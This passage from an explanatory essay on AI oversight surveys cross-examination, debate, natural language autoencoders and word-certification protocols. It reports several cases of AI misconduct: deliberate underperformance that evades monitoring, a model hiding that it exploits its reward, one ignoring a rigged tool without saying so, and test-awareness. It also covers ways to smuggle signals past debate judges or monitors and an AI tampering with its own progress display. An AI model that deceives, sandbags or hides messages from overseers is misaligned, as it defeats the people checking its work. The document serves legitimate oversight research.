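4. The AI points to the relevant entries, and the organiser checks them. If Lee's panel starts at 10:15 but Lee's keynote doesn't finish until 10:30, the check fails.
5. After a failed check, the organiser rejects the claim. After a passed check, a running evidence score rises, and the organiser accepts once it reaches a threshold set in advance. Otherwise they ask another question, and if the rounds run out they reject.

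The organiser can also ask for clarification. This uses up a round but doesn't add to the score.

The score depends on two numbers. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that they do carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

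The score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. If the person will tolerate a probability $\delta$ of accepting a false claim, the threshold is $1/\delta$. For Freivalds' test, $q$ is 1/2. If the person calculates correctly 98% of the time, $\bar{q}$ is 0.51 and each pass nearly doubles the score. If $\delta$ is 5%, the threshold is 20. Four passes bring the score to 14.8 and five to 29, so the person accepts after five.

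The first theorem concerns soundness. If the claim is false, the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, whatever the AI does. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The rounds don't need to be independent, and the AI may adapt its answers to everything said so far.

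The second theorem concerns completeness. Let $a_m$ be the lowest probability that an honest AI answers adequately in round $m$, and let $c_m$ be the value of $c$ for that round. If $K$ passes are enough to reach the threshold, and the person has time for $K$ rounds, they accept a true claim with probability at least

$$\prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m$$

Soundness therefore doesn't depend on the AI being honest, but completeness does.

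Both theorems take these probabilities as given and make demanding assumptions about them. The bound $q$ must hold after any conversation, which the organiser can ensure by listing every requirement before the dialogue starts and drawing from the list at random. The organiser can also follow hunches, as long as each round keeps a fixed probability of a random question. The bound $c$ must hold for any answer the AI might give, including a true one laid out to confuse the reader, so an average success rate from a group of volunteers wouldn't establish it. The claim must also be definitely true or false, so Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements and matters of taste. They note that nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably perform these checks.

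### The price of another round

Each extra round makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but it also gives the person another chance to fail a true one. The table shows this for Freivalds' test, assuming that the AI always answers adequately and that the person slips 2% of the time:

| Rounds | False product passes (perfect checker) | False product passes (2% slips) | True product passes (2% slips) |
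|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.00014% | 67% |

The figures for false products are upper limits. Someone who wants to accept at most 5% of false products and reject at most 10% of true ones must use exactly five rounds. No number of rounds keeps both error rates below 5%.

The person could greatly reduce this trade-off by redoing any failed calculation with the same column before rejecting the product, because a true product can fail only through a slip. If slips are independent, a true product would then pass all ten rounds 99.6% of the time, while the limit on a false product's chance of passing would rise only to 0.14%.

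A claim that could be wrong in just one place is much harder to check this way. Suppose the conference schedule has 100 requirements and breaks only one of them. A random question then has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. With $\delta$ at 5% and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser would need 332 passed checks to accept the schedule, and would almost certainly fail a correct one by mistake before that. Going through all 100 requirements once would be better. Freivalds' test avoids the problem because a single wrong entry in $C$ affects half of all possible questions. Random questioning therefore works well when someone can restate a claim so that any error shows up in many places. Mathematicians know how to do this for calculations, but it's unclear how anyone would do it for a medical diagnosis or an economic policy.

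Several smaller checks aren't always better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compared five rounds of Freivalds' test with direct multiplication of two 20 × 20 matrices, for a person putting the same total effort into either method. The five rounds limited false acceptances to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for direct multiplication. But the researchers assumed how mentally taxing each method is, and halving their figure for direct multiplication lowers its limit to 3.4%, which removes most of the advantage.

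### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model took the person's place. One model answered a question and listed subclaims that the other could check, and the second model accepted, rejected or challenged the weakest part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, of which they used 513 multiple-choice questions. If questioning works, the verifier should accept true first answers much more often than false ones:

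| Questions | Prover and verifier | False answers accepted unchanged | True answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

Haiku was useful as a verifier only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A person without the relevant knowledge might do the same.

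In a separate test on GPQA, the researchers gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, accepted the wrong answer in 6% of runs. When they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 9% of runs, a difference that could easily be chance.

The simulations provide little evidence about the theorems, because the verifier followed no prescribed checks, kept no evidence score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. They do show that a conversation resembling cross-examination can select better answers, but it can stop doing so when the questions get harder.

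### Two AIs and a judge

Someone questioning a single AI has to know where to look for flaws in its answer, whereas in debate a rival AI searches for them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. Two AIs defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which one is right. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

The theory shows how little the judge might have to read. Suppose Alice claims that a long calculation gives a certain result, and Bob disputes it. Alice writes down the outcome of every step. If she is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob points to it. The judge then looks only at that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for a calculation with $s$ steps the judge needs to read at most

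$$\log_2(s) + 3$$

bits. Most of these give the location of the disputed step, and the other three are its outcome and two inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps, that makes 23 bits. More generally, they proved that if an efficient debate can settle a problem at all, the judge can settle it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question.

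The result is impressive, but reading 23 bits may take a lot of work. If one of those bits records whether a clause in a contract is fair, the judge may need a week to check it. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), considered more realistic debaters, whose computing time grows only polynomially. Its judge consults human judgement much less often than the full calculation would.

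As in Juba and Sudan's work, a single prover can convince a weak verifier of anything in PSPACE. But the classical method for doing so needs a complete mathematical description of the calculation, and nobody can write one for human judgement. Theorists therefore treat human judgement in these proofs as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. The PSPACE result for debate still holds with this oracle, but the classical result for a single prover doesn't.

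In this framework, the oracle's answers define what is correct. A perfect debate leads to the verdict that people would reach if they had the time to answer every sub-question themselves. If they would answer those questions wrongly, the debate reaches the wrong conclusion without violating any theorem. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the truth as independent of the person's judgment, which may be wrong.

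Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on the doubtful assumptions that the two AIs have equal abilities and proper incentives, and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it wouldn't change if a small fraction of the human answers did. The verifier can then spot-check the human judgements. If the conclusion would hold despite errors in 5% of them, the number of spot checks needed is on the order of 20, times some further factors. They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right has little value. This is reasonable for a broad assessment, such as whether a report is mostly accurate, but not for the conference schedule or a contract that one bad clause can ruin. Other researchers have proved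 that no single-prover method can cover every calculation that consults an oracle, essentially because of cases like these.

A dishonest debater may be able to make a long argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find, even for an equally capable opponent, and Bob can't point to a flaw he hasn't found. Jonah Brown-Cohen and others responded in 2025 with a version called prover–estimator debate, in which an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to a dishonest opponent's, but only if the argument meets certain stability conditions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) only requires Bob to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample parts that could change the outcome, so he doesn't have to identify the flawed part. The paper also proves an exact limit on what debates that split problems up in this way can settle efficiently. The limit applies only while human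 judgement remains a black box, but getting past it might require something like reading the "code" behind people's judgements, which the paper considers implausible.

### How reliably people carry out checks

The most direct test of splitting up an argument dates from 2020, when William Saunders and colleagues ran factored-evaluation experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if judges assess each step correctly 95% of the time, a valid 50-step argument gets through without a mistaken objection only 8% of the time.

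Explanations can also make people worse at checking. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can question the AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering the question themselves.

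Two newer studies tested people who began with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, to judge claims about COVID-19. The judges could question the AI debaters, who had reference sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

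The consultancy average doesn't show how often judges changed their answers in both directions. When a judge started out wrong and the AI consultant argued for the truth, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. When a judge started out right and the consultant argued against them, the judge switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time. People could therefore tell a good case from a bad one only to some extent. Debate protected people with mainstream views best. They went from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

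Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, read three short rounds of argument from Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is substantial, though the judges still ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a useful guide. Weighting several judges' votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, and letting the judges discuss the question first added nothing.

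In both studies debate helped people while consultancy didn't. However, neither study came close to the 98% reliability in the Freivalds example. The studies also tested something different from the theory, since the judges weighed whole claims instead of checking one step singled out by an opponent. Zhang and colleagues propose a more informative experiment. It would give people the same claim and the same amount of time, and compare a single overall check, a set of small checks on fixed evidence, and small checks on evidence they request.

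Even if people do well on average, an AI might learn to exploit their biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about detective stories whose culprit was known. They rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or early framing, without adding new facts. In a study with 369 people, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever suspect it was accusing. The four techniques had similar effects, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any one technique.

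The result is a little less damaging to debate than the paper's title suggests. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had shifted at least one of six AI judges and hadn't shifted any the other way, so the manipulations were stronger than a random sample would be. They also left the opponent's arguments unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, which is the protection debate is supposed to provide.

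Biases like these matter more than random slips because repeating the check doesn't remove them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Someone who watched the same video again would probably make the same mistake each time. Zhang and colleagues' theorems allow for errors that depend on one another, but only if the person has a good chance of checking correctly no matter what the AI shows them. In a case like this one, the person has almost no chance of checking correctly.

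Lang and Forré propose working out what the evaluators believed they saw. If people approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they want a grasp, and developers can then reward real grasps. The results are theoretical. The method also requires a good model of people's mistaken beliefs, which is hardest to get when the AI understands the situation better than anyone else.

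Using another AI as the judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but most other AI judges didn't improve significantly and some got worse. Judges on panels of copies of one model tended to conform. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Such mistakes made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations examined.

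People may also choose not to check, even when they can. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models this as a collective problem. Checking takes effort, so trusting the AI can be sensible for each individual, but if everyone does it, shared standards of evidence decline. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Steering with true statements

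*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that a correct verdict doesn't make the whole interaction safe, even if the debate works perfectly. An AI can often win with many different sets of true statements, and it can choose among them to serve another purpose. In the paper's example, the judge correctly concludes that a bridge is unsafe, but the winning AI may have picked its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance was to blame, a question nobody had asked it to settle.

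The simplest case is a question with several right answers. If an AI has to name one cracked girder and girders at both ends of the bridge are cracked, it can name one at the north end to convey "yes" or one at the south end to convey "no". Either answer passes any check of whether the girder is cracked.

Holland and colleagues found a similar freedom in the 2023 debate protocol. There, human judgement is noisy, so Alice reports the probability of each step's outcome. Bob can challenge a report, and the judge then estimates the disputed probability by sampling human judgement repeatedly. Because such estimates are never exact, the judge has to tolerate small differences. Alice can use that tolerance by moving every report slightly up to signal one thing and slightly down to signal another. If the shift $\Delta$ is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes. Over $T$ steps, the information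 she reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact grows at least in proportion to

$$\Delta^2 T$$

until she has given the fact away completely.

The practical threat from this method looks small. If the conclusion is no more sensitive than the judgements behind it, the permitted shift under the protocol's formulas is about 0.0004, so conveying one bit would take millions of steps. The judge would also need tens of millions of samples to settle one disputed step, so nobody would run the protocol in this form. The proof measures only how much information the transcript contains, not whether a judge notices it or changes their mind. But ordinary language gives an AI far more freedom than a slightly altered probability does, and Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that presentation can influence people even when the facts stay the same. Another AI that reads the transcript later might also pick up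 signals that the judge missed.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting Bob also complain about a persistent drift over the last $W$ rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds while a steady shift doesn't, so the judge can detect shifts about $\sqrt{W}$ times smaller. With this rule, an honest Alice who is right still wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the rule catches only shifts in a constant direction. If Alice alternated between up and down using a code her intended reader knew, the shifts would cancel out and Bob couldn't report a drift.

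Zhang and colleagues' protocol limits this freedom in another way, although they didn't design it to. When the organiser writes the list of requirements and draws from it at random, the AI doesn't choose which evidence comes up. It can still choose its words, and it can answer open questions however it likes. An organiser who wants to prevent steering would have to ask mostly narrow questions, and would learn less about anything that wasn't on the list.

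## The case for translating the messages

Supporters of translation want people to turn an AI's opaque messages into words and check what they mean. Questioning the AI reveals only what people think to ask about, and checking its results may not show how it got them. A process that nobody would accept can still produce a good result.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool and report the result accurately. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Anyone who checked only the arithmetic would have passed the answer, even though the model had ignored the tool. A translation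 of the model's internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. References to deception appeared in the translation only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, supported the finding that the model had calculated 491 early.

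*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the general case that people who treat a model as an oracle can believe it only for outside reasons, such as its track record. If they know how it reached a claim, they can judge the claim on its content. This matters most in new situations, where a track record is least informative.

### Turning an internal state into text

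A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives one internal state, a vector $h$ from a single layer at a single token, and writes a short English text about it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

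$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Researchers can't grade the text directly because they don't know what the vector means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* instead counts a text as good if the vector can be accurately reconstructed from it. Accuracy is reported as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect copy. The NLAs for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

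Text can get a high score on this measure without being readable, and in some early runs it became garbled as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the passages that the vectors came from. This first stage is the main reason the text is readable, and it alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the copies on reconstruction, which raised the score, with a penalty that helped keep the text readable.

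There is good evidence that the texts are somewhat connected to what the model is doing. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, rebuilt the vector from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, the model was supposed to give an odd number, but it nearly always gave an even one because its instructions hinted that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made odd answers much more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't contain the answer. However, the model's behaviour in this test was brittle and didn't recur through Anthropic's public interface.

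The texts also contain many false claims, at about the same rate throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check against the input itself. They have no such record of what a model was thinking, which is what people most want from a translation.

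### A code that only the reconstructor has to understand

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats the NLA's text as a code like the ones AIs invent in referential games. The verbaliser's only audience during training is its partner. Suppose it wrote "refuse" wherever it now writes "comply", and the other way round, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the vector. The score would stay the same, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth. For any reversible relabelling $\sigma$ of the texts,

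$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

so no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a person will read the text correctly. Juba and Sudan's two speakers, whose dictionaries swap left and right without either noticing, are in the same position.

The proof shows that this kind of drift could go unnoticed, but not that it happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. That is fairly strong evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but a code that consistently replaced one idea with another might survive a paraphrase. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner deliberately started an NLA on implausible texts. It ended with a score of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but an AI judge found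 only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The standard NLA's figure was also low, at 7.6%.

Denamganaï then tested how much a reader can learn from the texts, using the published NLAs for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and just under 100 real conversations for each. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then up to eight rivals to each account with one or two claims changed. An AI judge had to pick out the true account after reading either the NLA's text or the transcript. Its score is the average share of wrong accounts that it ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 50%. Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge evidence from a different conversation to find a floor, and measured

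$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The results for Qwen were:

| Judge reads | Score against accounts of other conversations | Score against altered accounts | Floor for altered accounts | Gain on altered accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 97% | 99.9% | 60.3% | 99.7% |
| NLA text | 86% | 61.5% | 56.3% | 12% |

The gain from reading the NLA text was about 25% for Gemma. The texts were usually enough to identify the conversation they came from, but not to distinguish a true account of it from a slightly false one.

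The comparison puts the NLAs at some disadvantage. Each text describes the model's state at one token near the end of a conversation, and that state may not hold every detail. A linear probe, a simple statistical model trained on the vectors themselves, gained only 17%. The transcript's near-perfect score is also partly a result of the test's design, because another AI judge had read the transcript and removed rivals it couldn't confidently reject.

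To look for a private code, Denamganaï tested how much each NLA's texts helped its own reconstructor and the other NLA's reconstructor pick the true account. With Qwen's texts, the two reconstructors did about equally well. With Gemma's texts, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's, which suggests that the Gemma NLA had developed some conventions of its own. This advantage reversed when the true accounts were reworded, and Denamganaï has no explanation for that. Private codes can't be the main reason the NLAs did badly at telling true accounts from false ones, since both did badly and only Gemma's showed signs of a code.

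A second experiment concerned whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which the transcript alone doesn't show. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to D when the prompt adds that a professor favours D. The hint caused that answer. If the prompt says the professor favours B instead, the model answers B, as it would have without the hint. The two hinted prompts look much alike, and only running the model without a hint reveals the difference.

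A probe on the model's state just before it answered could partly tell the two cases apart. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. But none of the 465 texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint, and no reader of the texts gained more than 8%. This is more damaging than the first experiment because the information was in the state but missing from the translation. The test covered only one token position and two small models, so larger NLAs, or readings from elsewhere in the prompt, might do better.

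### Certifying one word at a time

Another approach is to test whether two AIs use a word in the same way, without translating whole messages. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing both agents the same sample of events and asking whether the word applies to each. The agents answer yes, no or neutral, and a public ledger records every answer so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. For important decisions, the agents may use only words that pass this test.

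Let $k$ be the number of events on which both agents gave a definite answer, and $c$ the number of those on which they contradicted each other. The protocol estimates an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction:

$$u = \frac{2c + z^2 + z\sqrt{z^2 + 4c(1 - c/k)}}{2(k + z^2)}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is about 1.645. A word passes if $u$ is below a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough.

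Suppose two content moderators, both AIs, judge whether 100 posts are "harmful", and the threshold is 5%. The word passes with one contradiction, which makes $u$ 4.4%, but fails with two, which make it 5.9%. If the moderators never contradict each other, the approximate formula requires 52 posts. An exact calculation requires 59, because it gives an upper limit of 5.6% for 52 posts.

Schoenegger and colleagues tried the protocol on two versions of a small Qwen model that they had trained to moderate content differently. With a threshold of 6%, "benign" and "sensitive" passed, but "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Restricting the agents to the two certified words reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6% on 50 new events, but it also removed most of the words a moderator needs. In simulations where the agents used words in randomly different ways, the protocol correctly certified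 nothing in 95 of 100 runs.

A certificate shows that two agents agree, not that they are right. If both call a fraudulent advert "benign" every time, the word passes. The certificate also doesn't show that a person would use the word the same way, unless a person replaces one of the agents, which the researchers didn't test. They acknowledge that certifying "high" and "risk" separately doesn't certify "high-risk". The limit also applies to only one word at a time. If a decision depends on ten words, each with an independent 5% chance of contradiction, the agents will differ on at least one word in about 40% of cases.

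Meanings can also change after the test. In one simulation, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6% after an agent's usage drifted, and a fresh audit brought it back to about 2%. A dishonest agent is harder to deal with, because it could answer normally during the audit and use the word differently later. In OpenAI's September tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to evade monitoring. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore seem optimistic in thinking that deceiving an audit this way takes more planning than current systems can manage.

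### Concepts with no human equivalent

An AI's messages can be translated only if people have concepts that match the AI's, and Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that they might not. They imagine a community where people are dying younger. An AI searches through medical records, weather data and much else, and finds a factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name, or it might not fit any category that people have, such as disease or violence. An AI could use such unfamiliar concepts even when it writes fluent English. For example, a credit system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may be using those words to express something else.

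Cappelen and Dever still think communication is possible, and suggest two substitutes for translation. In bridging, people find a concept of their own that does a similar job, as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. In integration, people learn the AI's concept and add a word for it, such as "gloobish". An easy definition, such as "whatever makes the AI's red light flash", would give people a label but no understanding. A person might instead learn from examples to apply the word as the AI does. They could then pass Schoenegger and colleagues' test without being able to explain what "gloobish" means. This skill would be enough for some joint tasks but not for judging whether gloobish things are dangerous.

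*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the internal states of language models. It distinguishes locating a concept from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern of activity, measure when it occurs and change the model's behaviour by altering it, yet be unable to say what concept it represents.

Pierucci and colleagues argue partly from mathematics that some properties of an idealised space of internal states have no finite description, because there are more possible properties than finite descriptions. This is true but proves little about real models. A real computer has finitely many states, so every property of those states has some finite description, even if it is uselessly long. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use concepts that people can't express. The lack of a word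 for a concept doesn't show that people can't express it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but English speakers can also see the difference and describe it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the methods a network learns when it generalises beyond its training examples. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain models through their internal mechanisms, can't succeed unless the conjecture is true.

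Existing research gives the optimists some support. Pierucci and colleagues list many human concepts that researchers have located inside language models, including sentiment, truth, refusal, place and time, and they accept that the overlap with human categories is substantial. But most of these studies began with a concept people already had and looked for it in the model, so they provide little evidence about what else the model contains.

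Familiar parts can also combine into something unfamiliar, just as a person can know every word in a tax code without understanding it. Still, the concepts researchers can locate give them a second source of evidence about a translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their NLAs' texts with features that a separate method had found in the models' internal states. The two generally agreed well, though the texts were often more specific than the features could confirm.

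### Checking the translation

Translation is most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. An outcome check would have shown only that the reply was in the wrong language. The NLA's texts referred to that language long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user wasn't really an English speaker. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

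Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents that were investigating a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in its own scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, the agents could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, which they couldn't reliably do with earlier tools. But the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights may have contained some of what that model was hiding. The result shows that an NLA can help an investigation, but it doesn't show that every text the NLA produced described the other model's state.

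The researchers used the NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The NLA's texts suggested such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the model's internal state towards thinking it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure.

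Denamganaï also proves that if the transcript settles a question, an NLA's text can't contain any information about the answer that the transcript lacks. Translation can add the most on questions about the model's own processing, which are also the hardest to check. The evidence then has to come from outside the text, such as from a run without the hint, an edit to the internal state or a search of the training data.

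Such checks take work, and so does the translation. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each state it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to translate every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. It also reads only one layer at a time, so a model with high opaque serial depth could do a lot of reasoning between readings. People relying on translation therefore have to choose which states to read. On one evaluation, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and found less suspicion of being tested in the NLA's texts than in what the model had openly written.

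## The case that the target-reaching task is exceptional

Sceptics can accept the guarantee for the grid, where a person who follows unknown symbols and watches the distance arrives within 53 moves. They object that the guarantee relies on features that few important goals share. At least six of them matter:

| Feature | On the grid | A task without it |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed goal | Everyone wants the person to reach the same square | Routing a new road that helps commuters but cuts through a farm |
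| A state in full view | Only the distance matters, and the display shows it | Prescribing a drug that relieves pain but slowly damages the liver |
| A reading at every step | The number changes with every move | Planting an orchard |
| A cheap check that the advisor can't influence | The AI sends the symbols but can't touch the display | Letting an AI write the tests for its own software |
| Mistakes that people can undo | A wrong move costs two moves | Amputating a leg |
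| A clear end | The display reads 0 | Keeping a dam safe |

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write software, distinguishes two gaps that help explain why the grid is so convenient. A requirement gap is the difference between what someone wants and the requirements they write down, and a model gap is the difference between the real world and the model of it that a test uses. The grid has neither gap, because wanting to arrive is the same as wanting the number to reach 0, and nothing exists outside the grid for the display to miss. Mathematics has no model gap either, because the formal system is the world in question, but the Navier–Stokes proofs show that a requirement gap can remain. In an open, changing world, people generally can't certify that either gap is closed.

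### What breaks when a feature is missing

Suppose two people direct the same walker. One wants the walker 3 squares east and 4 north, and the other wants the walker 3 squares west and 4 north. Each person's display starts at 7. Four moves north bring both numbers down to 3. From there, a move east or west lowers one number and raises the other, and a move north or south raises both. The walker can read both displays and still not know whether the next move is progress, because that depends on whose target matters more. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that current AI has a similar limitation, since it depends on a fixed standard of success that someone else supplies.

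A single goal isn't enough if the display leaves something out. An AI that could give directions in any order could lead the person to the original target by any of 35 shortest routes, and the display would count down from 7 to 0 in the same way on all of them. If the square one east and two north of the start were contaminated, 18 of the 35 routes would cross it. Or suppose each trip carries a 1% chance of some harm that the distance doesn't show. If the trips are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 100 trips is

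$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and it passes 50% on the 69th trip. All 100 trips would look like successes.

Now suppose the display stays blank until the person arrives. Someone who wrongly takes P to mean north will walk north forever, because the target stays to the east and the AI keeps sending P. They could give up after a set number of moves, but without the distance they don't know how many to allow. They also can no longer learn the code one symbol at a time. If they find out only at the end of a trip whether a whole codebook worked, they may have to try codebooks one by one, which is infeasible for a large code.

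The guarantee also fails if the AI can alter the display. To steer the person west, the AI could send P and lower the number only when they go west. Someone who first guesses that P means west will see the number reach 0 after seven moves, even though the real target is 14 squares away. A falling number is evidence of progress only if it would be less likely to fall without progress, and an AI that controls the display can make it fall either way. The person also learns the code from the display, so the AI can teach them any code. AI safety researchers often illustrate this problem with a vault whose cameras the AI can alter.

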